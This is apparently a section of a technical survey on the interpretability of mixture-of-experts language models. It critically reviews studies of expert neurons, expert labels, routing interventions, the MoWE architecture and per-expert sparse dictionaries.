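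A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every layer and every expert has a neuron that is right on exactly 90 percent of tokens, each expert receives an average number of tokens, and luck is independent across experts. The best of 32 dense layers would then appear to be right about 92 percent of the time, and the best of 1,024 OLMoE experts about 97 percent. The best of 6,144 Qwen3 experts would probably get a perfect score. These figures are only illustrative, because real experts share some test tokens and receive uneven numbers of them. But they reproduce both the advantage of MoE models and the trend with sparser routing, even though all the neurons are equally good.

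In the table of models, the number of available experts rises almost exactly with routing sparsity, from 256 in Mixtral to 6,144 in Qwen3, so the study can't separate the two as explanations. Mixtral is also the only model that runs as many as a quarter of its experts and the only one the researchers loaded with 8-bit quantization.

Even without luck, the best detector in a larger collection of neurons will usually be better than the best in a smaller one, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons inside its experts, while OLMo-7B has about 350,000 in its feed-forward layers. The larger collection could be useful to someone looking for a particular detector, but it does not mean that the typical neuron is cleaner.

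### What the router has already sorted

Herbst and colleagues probed each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They acknowledge this and describe the router as a coarse first filter. Their choice is reasonable in one way, because an expert's neurons never process other tokens when the model runs. For example, a neuron that would respond to both digits and French words is still easy to interpret if its expert never receives French.

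The filtering also changes the balance of the sample. The original 5,000 tokens are half positive, so a probe that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If 90 percent of the tokens an expert receives have the concept, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of

2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95

without any information from a neuron. The search for the best expert would favour such cases. The paper describes no step that restores the balance after filtering, and no probes trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the score comes from the balance alone. A sparser router can produce more uneven samples, so this effect could contribute to the trend as well.

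Filtering can also hide how widely an MoE spreads a concept. In an appendix, Herbst and colleagues count how many experts in each layer score at least 95 percent as high as the best one for the same concept. In several models, the plotted counts reach about 30 or more experts in a layer. A high-scoring "digit" neuron may therefore have dozens of near-equals in other experts in the same layer, and understanding everything the layer does with digits would require examining all of them.

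### Differences between the models

The paired models differ in more than routing. Mixtral and Pythia-12B come from different organizations, and Pythia uses a different activation function from the other eleven models. Even OLMoE and OLMo-7B, which share a developer, were trained on different data. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to routing alone.

Most of the concepts also involve the form of the text more than its meaning. Herbst and colleagues located examples of all but the parts of speech with regular expressions, which are rules for matching patterns of characters. A neuron can match such patterns well without representing meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) distinguished word detection from meaning in GPT-2, an older dense model, by comparing words with several senses. Of the neurons that detected a particular word, 67.3 percent did not distinguish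 between its senses, and only 0.1 percent responded selectively to one sense. It is an open question whether expert neurons also have an advantage on topics, facts or intentions.

MoE models may still have a real advantage. Dense models catch up as k grows, as one would expect if they spread concepts over more neurons, but some narrowing is inevitable because scores that start near 1 have little room to rise. A stronger test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, after restoring the balance. It would also give the dense model the same help by sorting its tokens into groups and its neurons into expert-sized sets before probing. Without those controls, the study is good evidence that MoE models contain clean detectors for many surface patterns, but weaker evidence that sparse routing makes neurons in general less polysemantic.

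### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues reason that one description might cover an entire expert if its neurons are fairly clean and its inputs are related. To write these descriptions, they first had to decide when an expert is active. They used the size of what the expert adds to the residual stream, g‖E(x)‖, where g is the router weight and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. The router weight alone is not enough, because a selected expert may still output a vector near zero.

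The researchers ran about 2 million tokens through each model in passages of 32 tokens and, for each expert, kept the 40 passages where its contribution peaked. Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of the 40, along with the three tokens whose scores the expert raised most at each peak, and wrote a one-sentence label. The researchers found those tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies an expert's output by the matrix that the expert's model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. Gemini then used the label to judge 10 of the remaining passages and 10 from other experts in the same layer.

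They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE and Qwen3, about 1,100 in all. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

When labels failed, they were usually too narrow. An expert in OLMoE's last layer responds to verbs that follow words such as "can" or "to". Its label mentioned only verbs of achievement and overcoming, because a few of the example passages contained words like "defeat" and "prevail". Every passage that matched the label activated the expert, but only one in ten of the activating passages matched it, for an F1 of 0.18. Another expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 examples contained "i.e.", although it also completed ordinary words and web addresses.

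The high scores apply to a small part of what experts do. An average OLMoE expert receives about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label comes from 20 passages and Gemini tests that label on 10. All of these passages were chosen because they contain the expert's largest contributions.

Herbst and colleagues also say that experts are coherent units and dense layers are not, but they did not label any part of a dense model. A whole dense layer runs on every token, so it would be hard to describe in a sentence. A fairer comparison would be between one expert and an equally large group of dense neurons, chosen because they tend to be active together.

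### The trigger-and-target test

A label can describe the passages that most strongly activate an expert without describing the expert's effect on the output. To test the effect, Herbst and colleagues had Gemini write new sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They used ten randomly chosen experts from each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert, and checked the sentences by hand.

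For every sentence, they used direct logit attribution to estimate how much each expert in the layer raised the target word's score. This method multiplies the expert's output by the target word's direction in the output matrix, treating the model's final normalization as linear. They then ranked the layer's experts by this estimate.

In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. However, only eight of OLMoE's 64 experts run on each token, and the other 56 contribute nothing. A place in the top eight therefore mostly shows that the router selected the expert, and only the highest ranks give much evidence about its effect.

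On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert did not run in 80 percent of cases. The researchers present this as a sign of specificity, but an average expert is inactive on 87.5 percent of tokens anyway. The contrast between these sentences and those written for the labelled expert still shows that the labels help predict when an expert will run.

Herbst and colleagues used attribution and did not switch off any experts, although they write that the test captures the model's "true causal mechanics". An expert can raise the score of "room" even when several others would have raised it enough without it, and later layers can amplify or cancel its contribution. Herbst and colleagues also note that the direct estimate is least reliable in early layers, and one of the three layers they tested is layer 4. They recommend checking labels with ablations before relying on them.

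### Are experts task specialists?

Herbst and colleagues use the labels to argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains or individual tokens. An expert in an early layer of OLMoE extends chemical word endings such as "-amine". One in a middle layer of ERNIE follows conjunctions and predicts what comes next, such as "like" after "boots and the". An expert in OLMoE's layer 14 completes terms from role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

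To check this without relying on labels, they sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar output directions, using from 10 very broad clusters to 5,000 clusters as narrow as words about bees. For each expert, they measured how the tokens it receives are distributed across the clusters, and did the same for the tokens whose scores it raises. They compared each distribution with the average for the expert's layer using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For their plots of whole layers, they subtracted the divergence that an unspecialized expert would get by chance in a sample of the same size.

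| OLMoE expert | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Completes game terms | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Completes parts of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive ordinary-looking tokens but promote very specific ones. The game expert, for instance, mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", but promotes words like "raid" and "spell". A routing record would make it look like an expert in function words. The third expert has distinctive input but varied output.

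Across OLMoE's late layers, the score for promoted tokens was far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as strong evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks. Part of that rise is mathematical, because merging small clusters into larger ones cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. Finer clusters will therefore usually give higher scores for any expert. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence of narrow specialization, because an expert in a broad subject should promote a distinctive mix of tokens even with so few clusters.

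The word "task" is also broad. Closing brackets is an operation that applies to any subject, but completing game terms is closer to a very small domain. Lasy and colleagues instead describe each expert as handling a collection of separate fine-grained features.

### Training three kinds of model on the same data

Mankash and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched models by training their own: two dense models, two standard MoEs and two models of a new type called Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE). All six had 19 layers and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, half from scientific documents and half from source code.

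Both routed designs have 768 experts per layer, with eight hidden neurons in each expert, and run 38 experts per token. In the standard MoE, each selected expert returns a full vector of 768 numbers, and the layer adds up the weighted vectors as usual. In MoWE, each expert also reads the entire input but returns a single number, which goes to one fixed position in the output:

yᵢ = gᵢuᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the number that expert i returns, and gᵢ is its router weight, which is zero if the router did not select it. If experts 5 and 9 both run, expert 5 sets only the fifth entry of the output and expert 9 sets only the ninth. Mankash and colleagues call this rule "read all, write disjoint". Monet and MoE-X, two other designs meant to be interpretable, focus on the experts and their neurons instead.

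### Scoring how specific a description is

Mankash and colleagues measured the readability of output coordinates, which are the 768 entries of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. For each coordinate, they took the 40 passages, out of 1,024, where its value was highest. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a description from the top 20 and rated how well that description fitted the next 20. The average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is r.

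A description such as "computer code" could fit many coordinates equally well. To correct for this, they also rated each coordinate's passages against the description of a different coordinate from the same layer, which gives q. They define specificity as

(r − q) / (1 − q)

The score is 0 if the coordinate's own description fits no better than the borrowed one, and 1 if its own description fits perfectly. They scored 100 coordinates in each of the 19 layers.

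| Model | Total parameters | Multiply-and-add operations per token | Loss on test text | r | q | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

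The standard MoE predicted text best by a wide margin, at nearly the same computation per token, but its coordinates were the least specific. Their descriptions fitted their own passages slightly better than in the other models, but fitted other coordinates' passages almost as well. More than half of the top passages were code, and different coordinates often shared top passages.

The last column gives the scores after the researchers replaced the coordinates with random directions at right angles to each other. This made no clear difference in the dense model and the standard MoE, so their individual coordinates were no easier to read than arbitrary mixtures of them. That is unsurprising, because a normal feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to the hidden neurons and not to the output, which leaves little reason for features to line up with output entries. In MoWE, the same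 change lowered the score from 0.523 to 0.384, so its readability depends on the particular coordinates that the experts write to.

The gap of 0.107 between the dense model and the standard MoE has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.031 to 0.184. This interval covers variation between layers and coordinates within one trained model of each type, not variation between training runs. The standard MoE also scored lower in an earlier, smaller comparison of 10-layer models trained only on scientific text, with 0.193 against the dense model's 0.388 in the single layer tested. The abundance of code in the later experiment therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

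### Separating the experts' outputs

Mankash and colleagues used an artificial task to show more directly what the disjoint-output rule changes. They generated pairs of noisy bit patterns from 32 hidden causes and trained small dense, MoE and MoWE networks to predict one pattern from the other. All three types did this equally well.

In both routed networks, the choice of experts carried about 3 nats of information about the hidden cause, out of a possible 3.47 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The routers were therefore about equally specialized. But each output coordinate and each group of coordinates was associated with fewer causes in MoWE than in the standard MoE, and silencing a group disrupted the predictions for fewer causes. Specialized routing alone was therefore not enough to separate the causes in the output.

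MoWE's coordinates might be easier to describe partly because they are usually zero, and not only because the experts have separate outputs. Each expert runs on about 5 percent of tokens, and its coordinate is exactly zero on the rest, whereas every expert that runs in the standard MoE can change every coordinate. A coordinate that is usually zero is likely to have a narrower set of top passages. The experiment changes both properties at once, so it can't separate their effects.

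The coordinates can also influence predictions. On the prompt "A right angle is 90", Mankash and colleagues set four MoWE coordinates with labels related to measurement to zero. The score for "degrees" before the softmax dropped by 1.79, while zeroing comparable random sets lowered it by less than 0.15 in 95 percent of 1,000 cases. The model still predicted "degrees", with a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.72, so other parts of the network also supported that answer. In another test, adding fixed values to seven coordinates made the first predicted token a refusal word on all 100 requests about building explosives. The same method had no effect on the dense model. The researchers did not examine the rest of the responses, and neither test included the standard MoE.

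MoWE's readability comes with worse predictions than the standard MoE's. Its loss was 0.035 lower than the dense model's, while the standard MoE's was 0.232 lower. However, the standard MoE had a third more parameters than MoWE and used 3 percent more computation. A developer who adopts routing to get a better model for the same computation would lose most of that benefit by choosing MoWE.

All these models are very small. The largest has 364 million parameters, about a twentieth of OLMoE's 7 billion, and OLMoE trained on 500 times as many tokens. Experts with eight neurons are also unusually small, since OLMoE's have 1,024 and gpt-oss-20b's have 2,880. The result might not carry over to models with fewer, larger experts.

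### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different parts of the layer. Herbst and colleagues probed the hidden neurons inside each expert, before the expert produces its output. Mankash and colleagues described the layer's output, after it has added the selected experts' outputs together.

Monosemantic neurons can still write to output coordinates that mix features. Suppose one expert has a neuron that responds only to chemical names and adds (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream, and another has a neuron that responds only to closing brackets and adds (0.8, −0.6). The first output coordinate is then positive for both chemical names and closing brackets, so describing it in terms of only one would be incomplete. Later layers can still separate the two features because their directions are orthogonal. The disjoint-output rule would give each expert its own coordinate, making both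 the neurons and the coordinates interpretable.

The studies also sampled differently. Herbst and colleagues looked for the best neuron in the model for each of 58 concepts chosen beforehand. Mankash and colleagues sampled coordinates without choosing concepts and averaged the coordinates' scores. A model with a few dozen excellent detectors could do well on the first measure but badly on the second if most of its coordinates are hard to describe.

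The results suggest interpreting an MoE by looking inside its experts rather than at individual entries of their combined output. Neither study measured whether an average neuron inside an expert is easier to describe than an average neuron in a dense layer trained on the same data. Mankash and colleagues have released their 19-layer models, so other researchers could test this by randomly sampling hidden neurons from the dense model and the standard MoE and scoring them with the same procedure.

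## Experiments that change which experts run

Even when a label fits the tokens an expert receives, researchers may not be able to use it to predict what happens without that expert. The trigger-and-target test of Herbst and colleagues left every expert running, so it could not measure this. To test such predictions, researchers have to remove an expert, swap it for another, or make the router select it.

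Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics can replace such experiments. They ranked the active experts by each of four statistics, including how often the router selects an expert and the expert's average weight when selected. They did this at 200 token positions per layer, in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then compared how much prediction loss rose after zeroing the top-ranked expert and after zeroing the bottom-ranked one. The top-ranked expert did not reliably matter more in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The router's weight for an expert on the specific token did predict the effect of zeroing it, but only weakly and only in OLMoE's last layer.

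One reason is that most removals have little effect. Engmann and colleagues also zeroed the seven highest-weighted of OLMoE's eight active experts in a single layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, this raised average loss by less than 0.083 nats, which is a perplexity increase of less than about 9 percent. In the last layer, it raised average loss by 0.431 nats, which is a perplexity increase of about 54 percent.

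### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, changed routing in many layers at once. They built on the finding by Ye and colleagues that different uses of a colon follow different expert paths, and tested whether forcing a token onto a path changes what the model writes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they steered the model as follows:

1. They chose tokens that express a concept or use, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion, and recorded each token's top-ranked expert in every layer.
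2. The most common of these experts in each layer became the target for that layer.
3. While the model generated text, they added a fixed number, usually 8, to the target's router score, usually in 16 middle layers.
4. The router then selected eight experts as usual, so it still chose the other seven itself.

For comparison, they gave the same boost to a random path, with one randomly chosen expert per layer.

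The clearest result came from a colon that introduces a variable's type in Python. Without steering, digits made up 8.7% of the characters the model wrote next. Steering the model onto the path for colons in clock times raised this to 79.2%, about nine times the unsteered share. Athmaram and colleagues describe the result as 44 times the share on the random path, but that path had itself reduced digits to 1.8%. The model wrote strings such as "188108824081" more often than anything resembling a time, so the path seems to control the form of the output more than its meaning.

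To test whether a path can capture meaning, they built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as on the random path, and 12.4 times as high for a second, held-out list of words. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path was not just raising the probability of the words used to define it.

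However, the generated text hardly changed. A money path made money words 3.6 times as probable as a random path did, but their share of the text stayed near 1 percent, no higher than with the random path. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reinforce themselves, because writing one digit makes another more likely, and that concepts do not. Consistent with this, steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60 percent. They did not run the same test on concepts, and the result for religion has a simpler explanation. The total probability of religion words rose from about 0.12 percent to 0.83 percent, which would still produce only about one religion word in 120 tokens.

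### Which concepts respond

Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly to steering and law responded weakly. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether concepts with rarer or more distinctive words are easier to steer, but neither property predicted the results.

Paths built for other concepts also made religion words more likely. The nature path multiplied their odds by about 5 relative to a random path, and slightly lowered the odds of nature words. The religion path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13. That is only about 2.5 times the odds on the nature path, so a random path is a weaker control than a path built for a different concept.

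Results also varied between models:

| Model | Routed experts per token | Concepts with their own path, of six | Probability of religion words relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 times |

Steering towards religion therefore failed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path, but the table gives little support for this. In OLMoE every concept has its own path, yet the model barely responded to steering. Qwen1.5-MoE responded more, although only half of the concepts have their own paths there.

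Part of the difference comes from how the two models weight their experts. Qwen3 rescales the weights of the selected experts to add up to 1, but OLMoE does not, so the same boost raised the total weight of OLMoE's selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its usual level, clock-time steering began to work in OLMoE, and the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28. Religion words still did not rise above their unsteered level.

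### The expert or its weight

Adding 8 to an expert's router score selects that expert and, because the router exponentiates scores, also multiplies its weight relative to each of the others by e⁸, or about 3,000. In Qwen3, the top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, and steering raised the target's weight to about 0.96. The output might therefore change because one expert has nearly all the weight and the other seven have little, regardless of which expert it is.

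To test this, Athmaram and colleagues made the router include either the religion expert or a random expert, and varied that expert's weight. As the weight grew, the probability of religion words rose from 0.25 to 1.4 percent with the religion expert, compared with 0.29 percent in the unsteered model. With the random expert, it stayed at or below the unsteered level. Random experts that matched the religion experts in how often they run, or in the size of their output, did not reproduce the full effect either, so the effect depends on which expert is included as well as on its weight.

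The effect also depends on the experts' weight. At a nominal weight of 0.42, close to that of a natural top-ranked expert, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, although the result for the separate word list was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Experts on the religion path may therefore have little influence on the topic when the router selects them at a lower rank.

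Forcing an expert to run shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Athmaram and colleagues therefore also removed one target expert that the router had selected by itself, and compared this with removing a similar expert from outside the path. Removing the target expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the other expert did, but the confidence interval included zero. The comparisons for other topics were also inconclusive. They did not try removing a whole path.

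### Reweighting and swapping experts

Milder changes can affect accuracy. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished domain experts, which the router selects often and confidently in one domain, from driver experts, whose router scores have a large effect on the output. They identified the driver experts by shifting each score slightly and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Multiplying the driver experts' scores by 0.8 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 80.1 to 75.2 percent in Mixtral, from 84.6 to 75.8 in DeepSeek-MoE and from 81.2 to 75.0 in Qwen1.5-MoE. The same change lowered accuracy on the broader MMLU test by at most one point.

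The study has no comparison group of randomly chosen experts, so these figures are hard to interpret. Hu, Li and colleagues also chose driver experts because the output was sensitive to their scores, so some effect was guaranteed. The scaling is ambiguous too, because multiplying a negative score by 0.8 raises it.

Swapping experts usually does little harm if the top-ranked expert stays. In four models, *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced selected experts with ones that had just missed selection. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the layer's output kept nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.949 (1 means identical direction). But low-ranked experts have small weights, so even very different replacements might barely change the layer's output.

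The top-ranked expert does not always matter more than the lower-ranked experts combined. Tian and colleagues measured how much loss rose when they replaced the top-ranked expert, and when they instead replaced all the lower-ranked experts together. Replacing the top-ranked expert raised loss more in every layer they tested in Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, but replacing the lower-ranked experts raised it more in OLMoE's middle and last layers.

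*UniPool* (2026) went further and replaced the router with random selection in one layer at a time. Averaged over the layers in the deeper half of each model, this lowered accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The other layers still routed normally and may have compensated. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) found that the effect of replacing an expert depends partly on which experts the model selects afterwards, so a removal experiment measures both the expert's own contribution and the later routers' response.

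### Routes the router did not choose

Averages can also hide the tokens for which the choice of experts matters. Yoon and colleagues studied Qwen3's last layer using correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they compared the router's choice with 32 alternative sets of eight experts by measuring the probability the model gave to the solution's next token.

On 79 percent of tokens, the alternative sets of experts gave the token an average probability above 90 percent. The router's choice gave it 99.6 percent and the best alternative gave it 99.8 percent, so the choice of experts hardly mattered for these tokens. On the 7 percent of tokens where the alternatives averaged 50 percent or less, the router's choice gave the token 40.2 percent and the best alternative gave it 60.6 percent.

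Part of that 20.4-point gap comes from hindsight, because the best of 33 sets will look good even if all of them are equally good on average. The router's choice was the best set for only 0.8 percent of these tokens, compared with 3 percent by chance, but it was among the best ten slightly more often than chance. This is roughly what you would expect if the alternatives are noisy variations on the router's choice, which would then tend to rank in the middle. Still, some of the gap could be closed without hindsight. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters, and slightly improved results on mathematics competitions.

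Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that routers underuse experts that hold rare facts. They removed one expert at a time, redistributed its weight among the others, and averaged the rise in loss over difficult tokens. In the layer they highlight in Qwen3, many experts whose removal raised the loss had low router weights. They then favoured such experts and moved part of the computation to layers that mattered more for difficult tokens, without increasing the total number of active experts. Average scores on tests of factual accuracy rose from 48.0 to 50.0 in Qwen3, from 38.1 to 43.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 33.6 to 35.5 in gpt-oss-20b.

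The improvement is better supported than the rare-facts explanation for it. DeepSeek's gain came mostly from two measures on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. DeepSeek's score fell slightly on TriviaQA, a more direct test of factual recall, while the other two models improved by 1.2 and 3.7 points.

### A router designed for control

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) shows that individual experts aren't necessarily interchangeable, even when many routes work about equally well. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters with different routing layouts, such as one large selection of experts per layer or three smaller ones in sequence. Five layouts ended with perplexities between 33.9 and 34.7. Even a router with frozen random settings reached 35.0, and a fixed rule based on a token's position reached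 36.0. A standard linear router did best, at 32.8, but had over five times as many routing parameters as the five layouts.

These models were trained with their routing in place, so their experts could adapt to the tokens they received, which they can't do when experts are swapped in a finished model. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two training runs and found experts that promoted partly similar words but had unrelated weights. A catalogue of experts from one run would therefore not apply to another.

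Their companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tests individual experts in the same small models. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Each expert has only one hidden neuron, so it adds a single direction to the residual stream, and the words along that direction indicate what the expert does.

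Several interventions had effects consistent with these labels. Moving tokens towards an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 percent, and rewriting its output direction lowered it by 46 percent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert from the layer's 1,024 would almost never have been running.

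On inspection, only about 15 percent of the experts were clear specialists and 65 percent were moderately polysemantic, although the paper calls them monosemantic by construction. Boosting an expert worked about as well in a model with an ordinary linear router, so the special router was not essential for control. Its advantage is that researchers can find the right expert without first running test prompts. Each expert has only one neuron, so these experts are much more like single neurons than like the experts in Qwen3 or OLMoE.

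### How often experts are a handle on behaviour

Experiments on groups of experts give stronger results in large models. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked models each factual question in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly, leaving out experts that were heavily used on many questions. They then blocked these experts, on average about 20 of 5,760 in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 of 6,144 in Qwen3.

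Blocking the experts found for a question made GLM lose 48.0 percent of its correct answers and Qwen3 lose 35.5 percent. Blocking the same number of random experts reduced correct answers by 4 to 5 percent, and blocking the experts found for a different question reduced them by about 7 percent. Both controls probably exaggerate the contrast, because they mostly block experts that the model was hardly using for the question. A stricter control would block other experts that were equally active on the same question. The method also works only for facts that a model gets right in some languages but not others, and it was less effective for facts the model gets right in most languages. Making the router favour the same experts did not help the models answer, so the experts were often necessary but not sufficient.

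In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) give the most direct estimate of how often a group of experts serves one purpose. They studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, and used routing records to choose six families of 16 experts before removing any. A family counted as selective if blocking it damaged its own kind of text more than blocking random experts did, and damaged every other kind at most a third as much as its own. The strict version required this rule to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals.

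| Family | Rise in loss on its own text (nats) | Threshold from random experts | Largest rise on other text | Selective under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | No |
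| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not given | No |

Five of the six families mattered for their own text, but only the Arabic one was clearly selective. Spanish and mathematics also passed a looser rule, Spanish by 0.002. Whether mathematics counted as selective depended on the measure, because blocking that family also lowered scores on a general reasoning test. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because its script and vocabulary are easy for a router to separate.

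The experiment may underestimate modularity. For each family, the researchers appear to have blocked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately in each layer might have produced more selective families.

Athmaram and colleagues note that researchers have also linked some safety-relevant behaviour to particular experts. Across all these studies, though, a single expert in a full-sized model rarely gives reliable control over a behaviour. Groups of experts do so more often, especially for output formats, a language with its own script and facts the model recalls unreliably, but most groups also affect something else. The parts of the model that a behaviour needs may not be grouped by expert at all. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports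 that removing the 10 percent of neurons most important for mathematics, wherever they were, cut the scores of all six models tested to about 1 percent or less on grade-school problems.

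## Sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing on mixture-of-experts models

If the components behind a behaviour don't follow expert boundaries, researchers need tools for studying computation within and across experts. For dense models, they usually use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders, and circuit tracing built on them. These tools also run on an MoE layer, because it still takes in one vector per token and returns one. But an MoE layer also involves a discrete choice between experts, which the tools' developers didn't have to consider in dense models.

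### Where a dictionary can sit

The simplest option is to apply an SAE to the sum of the experts' outputs, as if the layer were dense. The SAE then cannot separate the experts' contributions. If expert 5 adds a direction and expert 9 subtracts the same amount of it, the sum contains no trace of either. However, the sum has the same form for every token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares pairs of inputs, could therefore analyze the summed output of MoE layers as usual. It had to leave out its comparison of what happens inside the layer, because the two inputs may go to different experts and then have no neurons in common.

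An SAE trained on each expert's separate output would capture the contributions of experts 5 and 9 before they cancel. It would describe each expert's output, but not what in the token's vector caused it.

A transcoder models that step by predicting its output from its input. A transcoder for the whole layer has to reproduce both the router and the experts, including the jumps in output when one expert replaces another. A transcoder for a single expert avoids this problem because the model's own router still selects the experts, and each expert on its own computes a continuous function.

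### One small dictionary per expert

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) tested whether separate dictionaries fit better than shared ones. They gave each of the 128 routed experts in layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects an expert, that expert's dictionary runs and activates up to four features. A token routed to eight experts therefore has 4,096 candidate features, of which at most 32 are active. Bistras and Johnson trained one version to rebuild the experts' outputs and another to predict those outputs from the layer's input, each on 10 million tokens of web text.

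In two of the controls, the dictionary depends on the expert's rank instead of its identity, so one dictionary always handles the expert with the highest router score, another the expert with the second-highest, and so on. A third control keeps 128 dictionaries but reshuffles which expert uses which dictionary for every passage. The last two columns give the share of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs that each design explains.

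| How the design picks a dictionary | Features stored | Candidates per token | Rebuilding the output | Predicting it from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| By expert, reshuffled | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The expert-based design outperformed every control in all three training runs. For reconstruction, the most informative comparison is with the wide dictionaries, which store the same number of features but have sixteen times as many to choose from for each token. The very low score of 0.118 is less informative because all eight active experts receive the same input, so the input doesn't indicate which expert's output a reshuffled dictionary should predict. The rank-based dictionaries have a milder form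 of this problem, which probably explains part of the larger gap in prediction.

Some of the advantage may come simply from each expert having fewer neurons than the output has dimensions. Each expert has 704 neurons, and each neuron adds one direction to the output, so the expert's output lies in a subspace of at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions. A dictionary for one expert only has to cover that subspace, while a rank-based dictionary has to cover the subspaces of all 128 experts. Even experts with random weights would write to different subspaces, so separate dictionaries could fit better without the experts doing anything coherent. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that they have not measured how much of the gain comes from this. They suggest a comparison with the four neurons that contribute most in each expert, which would need no training, but have not run it.

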